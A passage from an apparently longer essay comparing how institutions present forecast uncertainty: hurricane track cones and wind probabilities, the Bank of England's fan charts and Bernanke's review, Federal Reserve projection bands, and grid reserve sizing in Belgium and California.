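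These two cases are illustrations, but the method also worked on a season it had not been fitted to. With a regression based on 2001 and 2002 alone, the circles for 2003 contained the centre 68% to 83% of the time. Goerss didn't report the average size of the circles, so it is unclear how much smaller they were than fixed circles with the same coverage.

The Center uses this information in a different product, which since 2006 has given the chance that winds will reach certain speeds at each place over the next five days. In *Improvements to the Operational Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probability Model*, DeMaria, Knaff and colleagues describe how a computer generates 1,000 plausible versions of the storm by adding randomly chosen past errors to the official forecast, then counts how many bring strong winds to each place. At first, the past errors came from all storms of the previous five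 years. Since 2010, the program has sorted them into three equal groups by Goerss's predicted error and drawn from the group that matches the current storm, so the 1,000 paths stay close together when the models agree.

For one forecast of Hurricane Gustav in 2008, the predicted error was mostly in the lowest third. Accounting for this raised the probability of winds above 50 knots by up to about 10 percentage points near the forecast path and lowered it by up to about 7 points farther away.

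DeMaria and colleagues reran the Atlantic forecasts for 2010 and 2011 without the predicted error, keeping the same official forecasts and record of past errors. Most studies lack this comparison. They scored both versions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the winds came, 0 if they didn't). The version with the storm-specific predicted error scored 1% to 4% better from one to five days ahead, and very slightly worse at 12 hours.

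That is a modest gain for a signal that explains up to half the variance in track error. Sorting into only three groups discards much of the signal, and DeMaria and colleagues call their approach very conservative. The program also draws errors in storm strength from the pooled record, which adds much the same uncertainty to every forecast. Local effects at a weather station reduce the benefit of an ensemble's spread in the same way.

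### The case for a cone that doesn't change

DeMaria and colleagues point out that the same 1,000 paths could in principle produce a cone that narrows when the models agree and widens when they disagree. The abstract of *A Probabilistic Tropical Cyclone Track Uncertainty “Cone” Using Multi-Model Ensembles* proposes a similar cone that, unlike a row of circles around one path, could also show when a storm is likely to take one of two separate paths.

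The public often misreads the National Hurricane Center's forecast cone. It shows where the storm's centre may go, but many people take it for the area in danger and feel safe outside it. James Franklin, who used to lead the Center's hurricane forecasters, told Scientific American that the cone is "designed to fail one third of the time". The cone also doesn't account for the storm's size, so more of the damage falls outside it as forecasts improve and it narrows. Its circles for three days ahead are now less than half as wide as in 2001–03.

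A cone that varied with confidence could make this misreading more dangerous. Suppose the storm in the example has damaging winds up to 120 nautical miles from its centre. The town 100 nautical miles from the forecast path gets these winds unless the storm veers at least 20 nautical miles away from the town or at least 220 towards it. The chance of damaging winds in the town is 67% for an easy storm and 58% for a hard one. But a varying cone would have a radius of 67 nautical miles for the easy storm, leaving the town outside, and 133 for the hard one, putting the town inside. Residents who treated the cone as the danger zone would worry less about the easy storm, even though it was more likely to bring them damaging winds.

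The cone's main use also makes a varying width less valuable. Franklin recommends it for a general idea of where a storm is heading four or more days ahead, and suggests then turning to other sources. Someone in New Orleans who wants to know whether a storm is likely to curve towards Florida doesn't need a precise width. An emergency manager who has to order an evacuation needs the probability of dangerous winds at a particular place. The wind-speed product gives that probability and already accounts for the varying uncertainty.

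DeMaria and colleagues also calculated the probability thresholds at which the area where strong winds were predicted best matched the area where they occurred. These thresholds suit users for whom a false alarm is about as bad as a miss. The researchers advise users for whom a miss would be worse to choose a lower threshold. This is the road manager's rule from the decision theory section.

Neither Goerss nor DeMaria and colleagues measured whether forecasters, officials or residents made better decisions when the stated uncertainty varied from storm to storm.

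### The Bank of England's fan charts

In February 1996 the Bank of England began publishing fan charts, which show bands around a forecast that widen further into the future. The full fan should contain the outcome 90% of the time, and the narrow band in the middle about 30%. The Bank made separate charts for inflation, growth and unemployment.

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. According to the review, which the Bank published in April 2024, staff first based the fans' widths on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then widen or narrow a fan if it judged that uncertainty was unusually high or low. It rarely did so. More often it made the fan lopsided to show that an outcome above the forecast was more likely than one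 below it, or the reverse.

The fans therefore had nearly constant width at each lead time, and the occasional adjustments mostly widened them. Kate Barker served on the committee from 2001 to 2010. In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell's collection of responses to the review, she recalls that the committee widened the fans during the financial crisis and that, while she was a member, it never seemed the right time to say uncertainty had fallen. If a committee widens a correct 90% fan by half and keeps it that wide after conditions return to normal, the fan covers nearly 99% of outcomes, and readers can no longer use its width to judge current uncertainty.

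Bernanke recommended eliminating the fan charts. His review called their construction "uncomfortably ad hoc" because the committee's adjustments had little or no basis in data. It also objected that the fans for different variables should affect one another. A wider range for inflation, for example, should have consequences for growth, but working these out would take hundreds of simulations. Most of the people the reviewers interviewed in the media and financial markets agreed that the charts communicated little, and the press rarely showed them.

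Bernanke's review doesn't test whether varying the width helps. It compares the Bank's point forecasts with those of other forecasters, but it doesn't compare the fans' widths with the forecast errors, or adjusted fans with unadjusted ones. It criticises both ways of setting the width. Basing it on past errors is a "defensible first step" but takes no account of changes in the economy, while adjusting it by judgement suggests a precision that the committee doesn't have. A width that followed measurable signs of uncertainty would answer both criticisms, although readers might still ignore it.

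The typical error (root mean squared error) in the Bank of England's one-year-ahead inflation forecast was 0.64 percentage points in 2015–19 and 4.60 from the second quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023. The average outside forecast had similar errors of 0.62 and 4.67. It is unclear whether anyone could have known in advance that the errors would be so much larger. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) notes that inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the forecasts from mid-2021, and attributes about half of that error to later rises in energy prices. A 90% range based on the 2015–19 errors would be about ±1.1 points, and even one five times as wide would have missed the peak.

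### How good were the fans?

Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, tested the fans more directly by checking whether outcomes fell in each part of them as often as the stated probabilities implied, using forecasts from 2004 onwards. The inflation fans passed all three versions of a test covering several lead times together, but the growth fans passed only one.

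The result for inflation is compatible with the misses of 2021–23. A 90% fan should miss about eight times in 80 quarterly forecasts, and all of those misses can fall within two bad years without making the fan look wrong on average. The same fan can be too wide in quiet years and too narrow in turbulent ones. As the weather example showed, checks over all cases together can't detect this.

Aikman and colleagues also built a rival whose width depends on current conditions. They used quantile regression on indicators such as past inflation, oil prices and stress in financial markets. With one indicator $x$, the width of a 90% range is

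$$(\alpha_{95}-\alpha_{5})+(\beta_{95}-\beta_{5})\,x$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the intercept and slope for the 95th and 5th percentiles. If the two slopes are equal, the width never changes. For growth, tighter financial conditions lowered the bottom of the range in the near term, so the range widened when markets were under stress.

For inflation, the fans assigned more probability to the actual outcome than the regressions did at nearly every lead time. For growth, the regressions did better in the tails a year or more ahead, though they failed all three versions of the calibration test. The comparison doesn't show whether the varying width helped, because the fans and the regressions had different centres. The committee's inflation forecast contained information that the regressions lacked, and Aikman and colleagues say its advantage was almost to be expected. A fair test would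 put the regressions' widths around the Bank's forecasts. Aikman and colleagues were still refining their models in December 2025.

### What the Bank lost with its fans

A central bank might do without a varying width more easily than a road manager. If it cares about the squared distance of inflation from its target and the economy responds linearly to interest rates, certainty equivalence applies, and it needs only the average forecast. But when the risks are lopsided, the average depends on the width. The Bank's fans joined two halves of different normal curves at the most likely outcome, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ below it and $\sigma_2$ above, so that

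$$\text{mean}=\text{most likely value}+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(\sigma_2-\sigma_1)$$

If a forecast has a standard deviation of 0.8 below its most likely value and 1.2 above it, the mean is 0.32 points higher than the most likely value. If both standard deviations double, the difference grows to 0.64 points. A committee that sets policy by the mean should then respond more strongly, even though the most likely outcome hasn't changed.

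Bernanke recommended dropping the mean forecasts as well, because they inherit the weaknesses of the fans. In the collection of responses, Richard Barwell calls this a retreat from the principle that policy should reflect all possible outcomes. Committee members would know that the mean was above the most likely value, but not by how much. David Aikman points out in the same collection that people could at least check the fans against outcomes over long periods, whereas it isn't clear how anyone could do so with scenarios. The economist Charles Goodhart argues that choosing scenarios is even more arbitrary than drawing fans. Barker agreed that the existing fans had probably outlived their time, and added that very wide ones can suggest to less informed readers that the Bank doesn't know what it is doing. (Experiments on how people read ranges found a similar reaction.)

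In April 2024 the Bank of England (2024) committed itself to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. Scenarios had a central place by the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April, after a conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. It describes three:

- In Scenario A, energy prices follow the path that markets expect and households cut their spending, so the shock doesn't feed into wages and other prices. Inflation peaks a little above 3.5% at the end of 2026 and ends slightly below the 2% target.
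- In Scenario B, energy prices stay higher for longer and feed modestly into wages and other prices. The peak is about the same, and inflation ends close to 2%.
- In Scenario C, energy prices rise sharply and stay high. Inflation peaks above 6% at the start of 2027 and ends at about 2.5%.

The scenarios show what would have to happen for inflation to reach 6%, which a fan chart can't. Simple policy rules suggest that Scenario C would require much higher interest rates than markets expected. But these rules are based on the assumption that everyone knows which scenario is coming, and the report's overview doesn't give the scenarios probabilities. Someone who gives Scenario C a 1 in 10 chance would expect inflation to peak at roughly 3.9%, while someone who gives it a 1 in 3 chance would expect about 4.4%. The committee had to weigh the scenarios by judgement, and voted 8–1 to leave interest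 rates at 3.75%.

Uncertainty was clearly higher than usual in April 2026, and the gap between the scenarios showed this. The old fans, if the committee hadn't adjusted them, would have shown only the average uncertainty since 2004. So the Bank's new practice may respond more to circumstances than the old one did, but nobody can count afterwards how often the outcome fell inside the range of scenarios.

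### The Federal Reserve's bands and its second opinion

Federal Reserve policymakers regularly publish projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates over the next few years. The Fed draws a band around the median projection, extending above and below it by the root mean squared error of past forecasts over 20 years. If errors are normally distributed and uncertainty is at its historical average, the band contains the outcome about 70% of the time.

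The policymakers separately say whether they consider uncertainty about each variable higher than, lower than or similar to its average over the past 20 years. Their answers don't change the bands, so readers get a range of nearly constant width and a verbal warning that it may be wrong.

Policymakers who describe uncertainty as "higher" don't specify how much higher. The band contains the outcome about 60% of the time if the true standard deviation is 20% above the historical one, but only about 26% of the time if it is three times the historical one. "Higher" could mean either, and a pension fund deciding how much cash to hold would want to know which the policymakers meant.

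The 20-year window also reacts to shocks late and for a long time. Suppose typical errors are 1 point in 19 of the years and 5 points in one crisis year. The root mean squared error is then $\sqrt{(19+25)/20}$, or 1.48, so the crisis year makes the band 48% wider. The band stays that wide until the crisis leaves the window two decades later, then narrows for a reason unrelated to current conditions. The Bank of England limited this effect by giving 2020 a lower weight. The changing-variance model from the first section would narrow the band sooner.

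The verbal assessments could in principle give earlier notice, since policymakers can look at current events. One could test this by sorting past projections by the policymakers' answers and comparing the average errors, as meteorologists do with forecasts sorted by spread. Professional forecasters' stated uncertainty about growth followed their errors only at short lead times, which suggests that the policymakers' assessments may be only modestly informative at longer ones.

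### Reserves that follow the forecast

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so grid operators pay power plants, batteries and large customers to stand ready in case demand, wind or sunshine differs from the forecast. Deciding how much capacity to hold is the same problem as a shop deciding how much stock to carry. Because shortages are so costly, the right amount is a high percentile of the forecast error.

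Elia, which runs Belgium's grid, used to set its reserve needs for long periods at a time. Since 2020 it has calculated them each day for the following day. Its software looks for past periods with similar forecasts, such as those for wind and solar output, and uses the imbalances that occurred then to estimate how much reserve would be enough 99% of the time.

California's grid operator buys capacity that can raise or lower its output within minutes. It aims to cover errors between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles in its forecast of net demand, which is demand minus wind and solar power. At first it took these percentiles from recent errors at the same time of day. Since February 2023 it has estimated them by quantile regression on the forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, so the amount it aims to buy changes with the day's weather.

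Under the rule, the operator doesn't buy the full amount if reserve is too expensive. As with the shop's stock, the best amount depends on the costs of a shortage and of reserve. If a shortage costs $1,000 per megawatt-hour and reserve costs $25, the operator should cover everything up to the 97.5th percentile. If reserve costs $100, it should stop at the 90th.

Varying the reserve can save a lot. Suppose the imbalance has a standard deviation of 100 megawatts on calm days and 300 on difficult ones, and the operator wants enough reserve to cover it 99% of the time. The table shows two ways to achieve this, and a third that adds a legal minimum of 600 megawatts.

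| Reserve | Calm days | Difficult days | Average | Shortages, calm | Shortages, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same every day | 616 | 616 | 616 | almost 0% | 2% |
| Follows the forecast | 233 | 698 | 465 | 1% | 1% |
| Follows the forecast, at least 600 | 600 | 698 | 649 | almost 0% | 1% |

Following the forecast cuts the average reserve by about 24%. The minimum reserve removes the whole saving, though it halves the risk on difficult days. European rules set such a minimum by requiring operators to hold enough reserve to replace the largest single source of supply that might fail. In Belgium, that is about 1,000 megawatts, the size of a large nuclear reactor. The forecast can reduce the reserve only on days when uncertainty in weather and demand pushes the need above that level. Reserves for too much supply can have a different minimum and a different saving.

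The minimum reserve also protects against errors in the interval's width. Without it, if the software misclassifies a difficult day as calm, it holds 233 megawatts in reserve and the chance of a shortage is 22%. With a 600-megawatt minimum, the chance is about 2%. Without the minimum, misclassifying one difficult day in 20 raises the average risk on difficult days from 1% to about 2%, which is no better than the fixed reserve.

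A correct width doesn't ensure that the reserve is useful. In its early years, California's scheme often paid for flexible capacity behind congested power lines, which couldn't deliver it where it was needed. The February 2023 reform addressed this by taking the lines into account when choosing where to buy. Because the operator changed the location and width rules together, simply comparing costs or shortages before and after the reform can't isolate the effect of the new widths. A fairer evaluation would calculate the requirements under the old and new width rules for the same hours, then compare their average capacity and the number of forecast errors that exceeded each.

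### Software and readers

When a forecast range widens, a grid operator's software buys more reserve, in an amount the operator chose in advance, so nobody has to notice the change or decide what it means. The Hurricane Center's wind probabilities are similar up to a point, because the program turns the disagreement between models into a probability for each town. An official still has to act on the number, but doesn't have to work out what a wider cone would mean for a place 100 nautical miles from the forecast path.

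Automatic rules suit the grid because the operator is the only user and knows roughly what a shortage costs. A fan chart's readers include pension funds, journalists and households with mortgages, who lose different amounts when inflation is too high or too low, so no single rule would suit them all. A range lets each reader draw their own conclusion, but the interviews for the Bernanke review suggest that few did.

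When software acts on a forecast range, a wrong width also has immediate consequences, while a human reader can overlook a misleading range. Frequent checking is therefore more important for automatic rules, and it is also much easier for the grid. California's electricity market produces a new forecast error every few minutes, so a month of data contains thousands, although neighbouring errors are similar. Grid operators can find out within a season that their reserves are too small on windy days. The Bank of England's record from 2004 to 2024 contains only about 80 quarterly forecasts at each lead time, and a central bank may wait decades for enough recessions to check whether its fan charts were wide at the right times.

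An institution that publishes for many users can still do part of the calculation for them. When a hurricane approaches, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map of possible flooding from the sea. For each place, the map shows the water level that has a 10% chance of being exceeded, which the Center describes as a reasonable worst case. The 9-to-1 shop would choose the same level, so it suits a resident for whom preparing too little is about nine times as bad as preparing too much. The map's uncertainty comes from historical forecast errors, so it has the same limitation as the cone. If the Center made the uncertainty storm-specific, residents would still read a single depth of water and wouldn't need to learn anything new.
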